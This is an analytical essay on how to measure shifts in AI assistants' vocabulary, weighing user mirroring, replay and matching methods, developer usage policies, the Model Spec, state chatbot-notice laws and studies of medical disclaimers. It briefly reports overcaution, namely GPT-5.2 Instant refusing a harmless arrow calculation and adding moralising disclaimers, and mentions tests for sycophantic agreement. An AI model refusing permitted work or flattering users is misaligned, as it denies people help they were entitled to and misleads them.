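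The dictionary is a weaker part of the study. It covered only 25.1% of all words in a validation sample. The three percentages must add up to 100, so the affective share can rise just because action words became rarer. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four models under test, sorted many of the candidate words into categories before a manual review. A second automated rating agreed on 85% of the common affective words, but Kouns had not tested whether human raters would agree with each other.

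Kouns also tested old models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, without a system prompt, so people using the apps may see different wording. The dictionary has no legal or institutional category. The study supports the claim that questions can greatly change an assistant's vocabulary, but its percentages don't apply to a typical month of traffic.

Kouns then put an instruction about tone before each question. When Kouns asked for "unconditional warmth", affective words in answers about the liar's paradox rose from 7.0% to 47.6%. ChatGPT began one of these answers with "Oh, dear one" and still identified the paradox correctly. A topic classifier could well give that chat the same label as one without the instruction. So if more people asked for warm replies, the decomposition would show wording changing within topics even if the assistant had stayed the same.

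### Mirroring

Users can also influence the tone without asking for a particular one, because assistants tend to adopt the user's register, which is called mirroring. A language model generates each word based on the preceding text, and in ordinary writing a formal letter usually gets a formal reply. Tantucci and Sparvoli compared AI and human dialogue and describe AI language as very successful at matching conventional expressions to their context.

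Changes in users' wording can affect answers enough to look like a change in the assistant. Suppose the 44-point gap that Blevins found for common nouns also held for "breach" in legal chats, with the word appearing in 60% of answers to users who had written it and 16% of answers to other users. If the share of users writing "breach" rose from 30% to 45%, the share of answers containing it would rise from 29.2% to 35.8%, even with the same topic and assistant.

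ChatGPT may have been mirroring its user when it swore in a chat that TechRadar described in August 2026. The site's senior AI editor was chatting casually with it about the series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it used the f-word about a character's behaviour. The editor had not used that word but had already said "God damn". Colleagues had noticed similar swearing, and a quick search found two Reddit threads about it. The editor suggested that ChatGPT was matching the tone of the conversation, which can override the default against swearing in OpenAI's Model Spec, but could not tell whether OpenAI had intended the change.

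These reports of ChatGPT swearing are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about an assistant that swears than about one that doesn't. ChatGPT may be swearing more because users have become more casual, or because a new version mirrors casual language more strongly. Only the second would require a change in the assistant. According to TechRadar, OpenAI had described recent updates as making ChatGPT better at adapting its tone to context, so the swearing could be a side effect of those updates.

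### Three ways to control for users

Replaying fixed prompts is the most direct control. An investigator sends the same questions to the old and new versions, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each. Because the users' topics and words are identical, they cannot explain a difference between the versions' answers. In the first example, if 5% of the replayed questions were on legal topics, both versions would produce about 640 legal words per million. Random variation between runs should be manageable. Huynh and McNamara, in *Evaluation of Linguistic Consistency of LLM-Generated Text Personalization Using Natural Language Processing*, had four models adapt ten scientific texts for a particular reader ten times each, and found no effect of repetition on linguistic features.

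Replay can also separate the two explanations for the swearing. The investigator sends both versions the same remark about a character, once with "God damn" and once without. If only the new version swears, and only in reply to the oath, then mirroring has become stronger. If both versions swear equally often in each condition, the users are the more likely cause. Neutrally worded prompts would not reveal stronger mirroring.

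A fixed set of questions can also mislead because the questions may not resemble current traffic and because models can respond differently to small changes in phrasing. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues studied the effect of phrasing in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, using yes/no questions varied with synonyms, antonyms and phrases that sought agreement. Asking each question in several ways would make the result less dependent on any one phrasing. Replaying the questions also requires access to the old version, or answers saved from it, and tests through a developer's API may lack the system prompt and stored user information that affect answers in the app.

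Replaying real conversations makes the questions more realistic, but the transcripts contain the older model's replies. Anthropic used such transcripts to test Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview for excessive agreement. It gave each new model part of an earlier conversation and presented the assistant's replies as the new model's own. This was meant to make the test harder, since Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. In a vocabulary test, the same consistency could carry the older model's words into the new model's answers.

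The choice of transcripts can also bias the result. Anthropic selected conversations in which earlier models had been too agreeable. If an investigator similarly selected conversations in which the old version had used "liability", the new version would probably use the word less often even if the two versions were identical, because some of the old uses had occurred by chance. Sampling conversations without looking at the old answers prevents this.

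Investigators can compare logged conversations without generating new answers. They pair chats from before and after a release that share a topic, language, length and type of user, then compare the assistant's wording. The comparison includes long conversations and the app's usual settings. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* describes a related check on a different outcome, the success of conversations. Experienced users had more successful conversations even after Anthropic controlled for task, model, country and use case.

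Matching cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as users' professions. A release can also change what people ask. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages about images and other media jumped when ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities in 2025. Similarly, a version that handled contracts better might attract more demanding legal requests, so chats with the same label before and after the release would no longer be alike.

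Outside researchers also have difficulty getting access to conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an Anthropic pilot in which three outside groups received summaries and tallies but never the conversations themselves. For one group, the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic drew about 250,000 coding conversations from a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare use before and after. The system can also run simple calculations on each conversation, such as counting messages. In principle, it could also count uses of the word "liability" without an outsider reading anyone's chat.

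The appendix also warns against forcing a category onto every conversation. If a classifier must name a legal issue in each chat, it may assign one even to a recipe request. Legal chats would then seem more common than they are, and their average rate of legal words lower. Adding a "none" option reduces the problem.

Controlling for the user's own words deals with mirroring more directly. A simple version compares only the answers to messages that contained no legal words. A regression, which estimates several influences at once, can use all the messages:

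log-odds of a legal word in the answer = a + b·V + c·U + d·V·U + topic

V is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. U is 1 if the user's message contained a legal word and 0 otherwise. The topic term gives each subject its own level, and a is the starting level for the old version when the user wrote no legal word. A positive b means the new version uses legal words more often even when the user has not. The coefficient c measures the strength of mirroring in the old version, and d is the change in that strength. If the only change is that people write "breach" more often, b and d should both be close to zero.

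The weakness of this method is that U records only listed words. In the TechRadar conversation, the swearing would have counted as unprompted under a control for the f-word, because the user had written only "God damn". Pasted text causes a similar problem. About two-thirds of the writing requests in Chatterji and colleagues' data were for ChatGPT to modify text the user supplied, and a formal document can encourage formal wording even if it contains none of the listed words.

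Users' topics are even harder to separate from the assistant's wording in later turns of a conversation. If the assistant introduces "liability" and the user repeats it, controlling for the user's word removes part of the assistant's effect on the wording. Using only the first message and answer avoids this problem but leaves out later turns, where verbal tics are more common.

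## Rules on legal and professional advice

Most of the published rules on legal and medical advice would add few new words to an assistant's answers. They are still worth checking if users' questions do not explain a rise in legal vocabulary, because a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its assistant mention lawyers and licences more often.

### Reading a rule as a prediction about words

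A rule can dictate a phrase, require behaviour that usually brings certain words with it, or only forbid something. For questions like the tenant's about the missing deposit, a developer might write "End every legal answer with 'I am not a lawyer'". This dictates a phrase, and an exact search would find it in nearly every such answer. "Refer tenants in serious disputes to someone qualified" requires behaviour. The answers should include "attorney", "solicitor" or "legal aid", but the assistant can choose among them, so the investigator has to search for a range of phrases. "Do not draft court filings" gives the investigator no new word to search for. The drafts and their legal words should disappear, and refusals may replace them.

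A developer's usage policy sets terms for users and for businesses that build on the model, but it changes the assistant's words only if someone incorporates it into training, a system prompt or a filter. OpenAI has a separate document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a study of how further training weakens a model's safeguards, lists legal and medical advice among the uses that OpenAI's policy restricted but its models did not prevent.

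### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI has restricted professional advice for years, though the wording has changed. In its 2023 policy, it told users not to rely on its models "as a sole source of legal advice". A 2024 version, which *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) quotes, barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional had reviewed it and the provider had disclosed the AI's role and its "potential limitations". To meet the disclosure condition, a company selling a lease-checking tool would have needed something like a disclaimer, with words such as "AI-generated" and "may contain errors".

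OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, dropped the disclosure requirement. The new text forbids "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It gives no reason to expect additional words in ChatGPT's answers. Without the disclosure requirement, products that other businesses build might even carry fewer disclaimers.

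Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's policy update as mostly a change in wording, and ChatGPT still drafted contracts when asked. Many readers understood the update differently. On 3 November, Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, told an audience of lawyers that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any legal or medical advice. Rumours on LinkedIn went further, claiming that ChatGPT itself was no longer allowed to give such advice, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Some lawyers celebrated what they thought was a ban.

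The policy addresses the person using ChatGPT. The confusion came largely from the word "provision", which led readers to assume that ChatGPT was the provider. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explains the line as a warning to users to consult a professional before acting on the advice in ways that could harm other people.

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, replied that the terms were not new and that "model behavior remains unchanged". The first claim is roughly right. Someone had printed the text from OpenAI's website on 3 October, a month before the rumour, and the restriction was older still, although OpenAI had since dropped the disclosure condition. The second claim is a company's statement about its own product. ChatGPT still drafted contracts, but this only partly supports the claim, since an assistant could keep drafting them while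 adding more warnings. A better check would be to put the same legal questions to saved versions from before and after 29 October.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, is clearer about who must comply. The rule now covers "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice", so it plainly doesn't apply to a tenant asking about their own lease. A new sentence forbids stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials, which should make phrases such as "as your attorney" rarer in products with a lawyer persona. A cautious business might also add "I am not a lawyer" to its system prompt in response, which would increase legal vocabulary even though the policy doesn't require the phrase.

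Other developers have similar policies. In 2024, Anthropic required a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields before anyone passed it on, while Meta and Google forbade the unlicensed practice of a profession. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found specific clauses on professional advice at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a similar one in Google's wider terms for developers. These clauses require human review or forbid a use, and none of the quoted ones includes a sentence that the assistant must write.

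Fear of lawsuits can shape a company's documents without changing its assistant's answers. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give legal advice, and that OpenAI's terms make such a claim harder. The terms can have this effect even if ChatGPT never repeats them. OpenAI also warns readers on its help page *Responsible and safe use* that ChatGPT "is not a licensed professional". A count that included terms and help pages would find plenty of legal vocabulary, but those words would not be evidence about the assistant's answers.

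### Notices required by law

Statutes on companion chatbots come closer to prescribing specific wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to issue a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. It sets no separate start date for its notices, so they became compulsory on 1 January 2026 under the state's usual timetable.

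New York's law, which the legislation database AGORA reproduces in *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), imposes similar duties. The state enacted it on 9 May 2025. Operators must tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives 5 November 2025 as the start date for these notices. Operators must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a service such as the 988 hotline.

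Both legislatures left the exact wording open. An earlier proposal for the same part of New York law, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required written notices to state, in bold capitals of at least 16 points, that the companion "is a computer program and not a human being" and "is unable to feel human emotion". An investigator could have measured compliance with that bill using one exact search, but under the enacted law also has to look for equivalents such as "I'm an AI" and "you're talking to a machine".

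| Rule | What it demands | Words to look for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI policy, 2024 | Professional review and disclosure by whoever offers the advice | "AI-generated", "may contain errors", in other businesses' products |
| OpenAI policy, October 2025 | No tailored licensed advice without a professional | None |
| OpenAI policy, November 2026 | The same for people who build or offer tools; no claims that the AI has credentials | Fewer uses of "as your attorney" |
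| California law | Notice, crisis referral, breaks for minors | "AI", "not human", "suicide hotline", "crisis text line", "take a break" |
| New York law | Notice and crisis referral | "not a human", "988", "crisis text line" |
| New York bill, not enacted | A fixed sentence and crisis referral | "is a computer program and not a human being" |

The two laws require no legal vocabulary, so if "liability" became more common after they took effect, their text would not explain it. Of the words they do require, "crisis" and "hotline" could count as therapeutic if the investigator put them on the list of therapeutic words.

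The required notices may not appear in the model's answers, since an operator could show them as a banner above the chat. A count of the model's output would miss notices shown this way. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how often they issued crisis referrals, which are one kind of required notice, and the state will publish data from those reports.

The laws may not cover every general assistant. California's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions, which might describe an assistant with memory. New York's definition is narrower, requiring that the system remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. New York also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. An operator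 unsure whether the laws apply might add the notices anyway, because New York can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day and injured users in California can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

### The fall in medical disclaimers

The most detailed count of professional disclaimers in assistants' answers comes from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they sent each question three times to every model through its developer's API, with default settings. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and reviewed them by hand.

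| Models' release year | Answers with a disclaimer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Nine, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The yearly averages hide large differences between topics and between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about drug safety. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. If the nine models were weighted equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for 6.4 percentage points of that year's 7.5% average.

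Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year (p = 0.028). Fitting a line to the four yearly averages gives exactly the same result, so the trend appears to rest on four points, the first of which comes from a single model. Extending the line by one year gives an impossible rate of about −8%. Comparisons within each company are more convincing. The rate fell from 16.5% in GPT-4 to zero in GPT-4.5, from 7.3% in Claude 3 Opus to 1.8% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 6% in Grok Beta to zero in Grok 3. However, all the tests took place in 2025, so the figures for older models describe the versions available then, which their developers may have updated since release.

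The team also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images, and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The results for individual models do not fit the second figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models gave almost none, so an equal average of the four is about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers about images roughly halved.

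Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have dropped the warnings as their models improved, but newer models were probably more accurate and also different in many other ways. Sharma and colleagues could not link the decline to particular design changes, because developers do not publish how these safety features work. OpenAI later reduced disclaimers in GPT-5.3 Instant.

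Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model was not a medical professional as disclaimers, but not advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician". Suppose an old version disclaims in 300 of 1,000 answers and refers the user to a doctor in another 300, while a new version never disclaims and refers the user in 600. The measured disclaimer rate would fall from 30% to zero, although the same number of answers contained a caution.

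*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. It found that 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% stated that the model was not qualified. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark for medical answers, cites another 2026 evaluation, which covers both disclaimers and referrals at different levels of urgency.

The 11% comes from a different set of questions, all about mental health, where disclaimers had been relatively common, so it is not evidence that disclaimers have returned since 2025. It is also an average across models whose rates varied widely, with no clear pattern by model family or generation. Twenty-one models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%.

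Answers also recommended a professional more often when the same cases came from a patient or caregiver (95%) than when they came from a clinician (66%). If clinicians' share of the questions rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would fall from about 92% to 86%, even if no model changed.

These figures cannot replace a count of legal disclaimers. A legal version of the test would use a fixed set of questions on topics such as leases, wills and dismissals, and count "I am not a lawyer" separately from "consult a licensed attorney". If referrals replaced disclaimers, legal vocabulary might not fall, since both phrases contain a legal word.

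### Whether disclaimers help

Sharma and colleagues regard the decline in medical disclaimers as a danger. Fluent answers can sound like a doctor's advice, and a person who trusts a wrong one may delay treatment. A more accurate model could increase this risk by giving users less reason to doubt its answers. The researchers want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is.

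A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help readers identify the risky ones, so they may learn to skip it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were a poor guide to danger because the model almost never included them in answers about drug interactions, some of which can be fatal. A warning such as "Ask a pharmacist before taking these together" identifies the risk and gives the reader a next step, without mentioning the model's qualifications.

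Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, but they argue that companies use warnings against doing so to shift the blame to users while still profiting from the questions. On this view, a disclaimer does little for safety if everything else about the product encourages people to rely on its answers.

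The case for specific warnings in risky answers is stronger than the case for the same warning in every answer, and the proposal to adapt disclaimers to the question partly answers the objection. But Sharma and colleagues counted phrases and did not test readers, so their results cannot show whether the decline harmed anyone. Finding out would take an experiment that gave people the same answer with no warning, a routine warning or a specific one, and recorded what they did next.

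### Comparing a rule's date with the wording's

A rule that caused a change in wording should come before it, or at least the developer should have known that the rule was coming. This sounds easy to check, but several relevant events can fall close together, as they did in autumn 2025:

- By 3 October, OpenAI's new policy was on its website.
- On 13 October, California's governor approved SB 243.
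- On 29 October, OpenAI's policy took effect.
- By 3 November, the press was reporting a policy against legal and medical advice.
- On 5 November, New York's notice requirement took effect.

If "licensed professional" had become more common in ChatGPT's answers in the first week of November, any of these events might have seemed to explain it. Even if OpenAI had changed nothing, users who had heard the rumour might have asked whether ChatGPT could still give advice that "requires a license", and the assistant would probably have repeated their words.

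Coincidences are also likely when there are many dates to choose from. Suppose an investigator links a change to a rule whenever it occurs within 30 days after the rule. Four rules in a year would cover 120 days if those periods didn't overlap, so a change on a random day would have about a one-in-three chance of being linked to a rule.

Some dated policy updates don't change any rules. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists an update to OpenAI's usage policies on 25 June 2026, effective the same day. The update only removed a list of interface languages from the top of the page. A changelog can also omit a rule change. OpenAI's entry for 21 October 2026 mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but not the rewritten rule on licensed advice. Investigators should therefore compare the full texts of the old and new versions.

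For each rule, it helps to record when the text became public, when it took effect and when the developer next changed the model or system prompt. Operators had six months between the enactment of New York's law and the start of its notice requirement, so some may have added notices early. But a rule taught in training can't affect answers until the developer releases a new version of the model, which may be months later.

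Before looking at the answers, the investigator writes down which words the rule should change, and in which topics. Asking the same questions every week then shows when the wording changed. Topics that the rule doesn't cover serve as a comparison. Suppose that after a rule on licensed advice, referrals to a lawyer rise from 40% to 46% of legal answers, while advice to call a professional rises from 30% to 35% of answers about home repairs. If both rates would have risen by the same number of percentage points without the rule, the rule accounts for only one of the six points.

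Similarly, a jump in "not a human" notices in New York on 5 November 2025, with no change in Ohio, would be strong evidence that the law caused it. Comparing the states would not work if the operator introduced the notices everywhere at once, though their wording and three-hour interval could still point to the law.

Timing can also be evidence that a rule did not cause a change in answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. OpenAI's changelog lists no revision of the usage policies between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025. The 2024 policy, which required disclosure, was apparently in force throughout, so a revision of the published policy cannot explain the fall. OpenAI might have changed its training data, its ratings or its unpublished instructions.

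## Rules on sexual, affectionate and therapeutic language

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a different kind of rule for each group of intimate words. Models should not write erotica. They may be warm, but they must not draw a user away from other people. They should acknowledge a user's feelings when the user raises a mental health problem. If a new model followed these rules more closely than its predecessor, sexual words should become rarer and therapeutic words more common, while affectionate words could become either rarer or more common. The three groups therefore need separate counts.

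### Fixed rules and defaults

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Model Spec one of five levels of authority. Root rules hold in every conversation. Only OpenAI can vary system rules between products or groups of users. Businesses that build on the model can override developer-level rules, and both businesses and users can explicitly override user-level rules. Context alone can override guidelines. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing, so the reports of ChatGPT swearing in casual chats don't show that OpenAI changed a rule.

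| Language | OpenAI's rule in October 2025 | Level | What can change it in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Never, though factual, non-graphic educational discussion is allowed | Root | Nothing |
| Erotica | Only in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts | System | A system message from OpenAI |
| Swearing | Avoid it | Guideline | A request or the context |
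| Emotional closeness | No relationship that undermines the user's ties to other people, and no unprompted flirtation | Root | Nothing |
| Self-harm, delusions and mania | Never encourage them, and direct people in danger to immediate help | Root | Nothing |
| Manner of mental health support | Acknowledge feelings, avoid judgement and suggest further support when appropriate | User | An explicit instruction from the user or a business |

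OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to these rules, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries describe new guidance for teenagers but mention no change for adults on erotica, closeness or distress, although the August update also included unspecified small changes.

A strict rule against erotica still leaves many sexual words in the answers. If a user asks what happens during intercourse, OpenAI wants the model to explain it, and the sample answer begins with arousal. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the model should say that it can't create sexually explicit content and then write a milder version. Both answers follow the rule but would add to a count of sexual words. When a user asks why the model won't write erotica, the sample reply cites OpenAI's policies, which adds an institutional word.

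A count based on a list of endearments would miss both replies that OpenAI gives as unacceptable examples under its rule on closeness. In one, the model tells a user "you mean the world to me", and in the other it tells a lonely user that it wishes it could hold them. Neither contains "sweetheart", "darling", "dear" or "hug". The acceptable reply to the lonely user is also warm, but it only offers to talk. An investigator would need to count the assistant's claims of feeling for the user separately from offers of help such as "I'm here if you'd like to talk".

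OpenAI's guidance on mental health comes close to supplying the exact wording. It suggests calling a reaction "completely understandable" and praising the strength it takes to reach out. It gives "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as an example of a bad reply to a suicidal user. For legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI asks for a concise disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both. Unlike the usage policies, this rule gives a reason to expect words such as "licensed" in answers about a lease, though a business can turn it off. A model that followed both rules would use fewer professional disclaimers in conversations about mental health and keep them for law and medicine.

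The supportive manner is a default that users can change, so someone who writes "Just the facts, no sympathy" should receive fewer therapeutic words. If that person is in immediate danger, the model should still urge them to get help.

Anthropic has similar limits. The version of its usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibits erotic chats and depictions of sex acts. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes the ban on child sexual abuse material one of a few constraints that no instruction can lift. Anthropic allows Claude to give emotional support but wants it to help people find other support too. Users can ask Claude to swear and, if there are no signs of risk, to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles. If Claude used the word "therapist" less often, the reason could therefore be only that more users had said they wanted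 to vent.

Companies also have unpublished rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. It allowed romantic and sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called those examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. The document doesn't show how often the chatbots used romantic words, because it described the replies Meta would accept rather than those it preferred. Any fall in those words is more likely to have come from the later training than from the deletion.

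The same assistant may also follow different rules for users of different ages. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which say that ChatGPT should refuse sexualised role-play and encourage teenagers at risk to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) announced a separate version for teenagers. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. A count across all accounts might then show fewer sexual words and more uses of "trusted adult", even if the answers given to adults had stayed the same. Tests need accounts of known age, and the investigator should check which version each account receives.

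### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to release this "adult mode" in December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and then postponed it again without a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 25 March that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments.

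Advisers had warned about unhealthy attachments, and investors saw too little profit to justify the risk. OpenAI's age-prediction system misjudged the age of about one user in ten. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* gives similar reasons, though OpenAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

There has been no known launch since then. OpenAI lists none in its release notes up to 18 August 2026, but those notes cover models and might omit a new product setting.

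In the Model Spec that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, the rule against erotica remained, and the company was only exploring the idea of relaxing it. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* describes the relaxation in the present tense, as though it were already happening. An investigator who relied on press coverage might therefore date a new rule to October 2025 and wrongly attribute an increase in sexual words in ChatGPT's answers to a permission that never reached users.

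Lifting that rule would not have been enough, because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. According to The Next Web, engineers found it difficult to make the models produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual content, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and that material was hard to filter out.

The announcement could have raised the count indirectly by leading more people to request erotica. ChatGPT would then have refused more often, and each refusal that mentioned "sexually explicit content" would have added to the count. Sending the same requests before and after the announcement would rule this out.

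### The distress changes of October 2025

OpenAI released its changes for users in distress, unlike adult mode. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of its main model at the time, to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services. OpenAI wanted the model to do this with "language that feels supportive and grounding", so any increase in therapeutic wording in these conversations would be intentional.

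OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company made the changes by writing detailed guides to good and bad responses, training the model further, and using the guides to measure the results. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's answers. In one sample conversation, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do this and that the user is not alone, suggests slow breathing and naming nearby objects, and asks whether the user would feel able to talk to a professional, a friend or a doctor.

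OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Problem | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Responses that met OpenAI's standard in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

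The percentages in the first two columns are relative reductions. A 65% reduction could mean undesired responses fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rate for real use. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of their ratings. The automated scores come from deliberately difficult conversations and measure how well the model follows guides that OpenAI also used to train it.

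All three measures improved on every problem, which is good evidence that the model moved closer to OpenAI's standard. They don't show how much its vocabulary changed, because a response could meet the standard if the model stopped agreeing with a delusion but added no comforting phrases.

The update also had different aims for affectionate and therapeutic language. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the new sample reply is friendly but encourages them to spend time with people. Such training should reduce declarations of a special bond, while the training on distress should add phrases such as "you deserve support".

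The conversations that OpenAI targeted are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment. The categories overlap, so together they make up at most 0.09% of messages. Even if every answer to these messages gained a therapeutic phrase, the share of all answers containing one would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A larger rise would have to come from answers to other messages, such as the 1.9% that Chatterji and colleagues found were about relationships and personal reflection.

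Models could produce such a rise by seeing distress where there is none. OpenAI wants its models to notice indirect signals, as when someone who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, but a model that looks for hints will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a million users send one message each, and 900 of the messages show one of the three problems. If the model offers comfort in reply to 90% of these and 1% of the rest, it will comfort 810 users who need it and about 9,990 who don't. More than nine in ten comforting replies would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges a similar trade-off in the system it uses to count these conversations, but doesn't report how often the model makes this mistake.

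### "You're not broken"

By early 2026, users were complaining about comfort they hadn't asked for. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes people on Reddit who felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions. These complaints show that people noticed the comforting phrases, but not how common the phrases were.

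OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the 3 March announcement of a new model, acknowledged that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. In the new model, OpenAI reduced phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath", along with unnecessary refusals, moralising preambles and disclaimers. The change was deliberate, since OpenAI named the wording it wanted to cut and said it was responding to feedback.

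In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", while GPT-5.3 Instant's opens with the difficulties of dating in the city. OpenAI presents the new answer as free of unnecessary reassurance, but it still includes a statement that the cause isn't usually something wrong with the person, and later "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". Both answers reassure the user more than once, but a search for "you're not broken" would find one use in the old answer and none in the new one.

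The therapeutic words suggested earlier would be no more useful, since neither answer contains "trauma", "healing", "coping" or "your feelings are valid". The newer one mentions "avoidant attachment styles", a psychological term that fits the question. To measure this change, an investigator would need a list of reassuring phrases and readers to judge whether the user had expressed any worry that called for them.

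In OpenAI's other example, which concerns caution, a user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explains at length what it can't do, because accurate calculations could make a weapon more effective. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's speed and weight and starts calculating. This change would reduce refusal language, but a count of therapeutic words wouldn't show it.

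The announcement illustrates these changes with selected examples but gives no phrase counts, so it can't show how often either model used "you're not broken" or how much less often the new model does. Some of the reduction may have come earlier, from a 10 February update that, according to OpenAI, made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone".

A new model that drops one habit may still have others. On 16 March, less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant again to reduce teasing offers such as "If you want…". The same phrase appears in the sample answers OpenAI had published to show the new model's better style.

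### Was the comforting tone a side effect?

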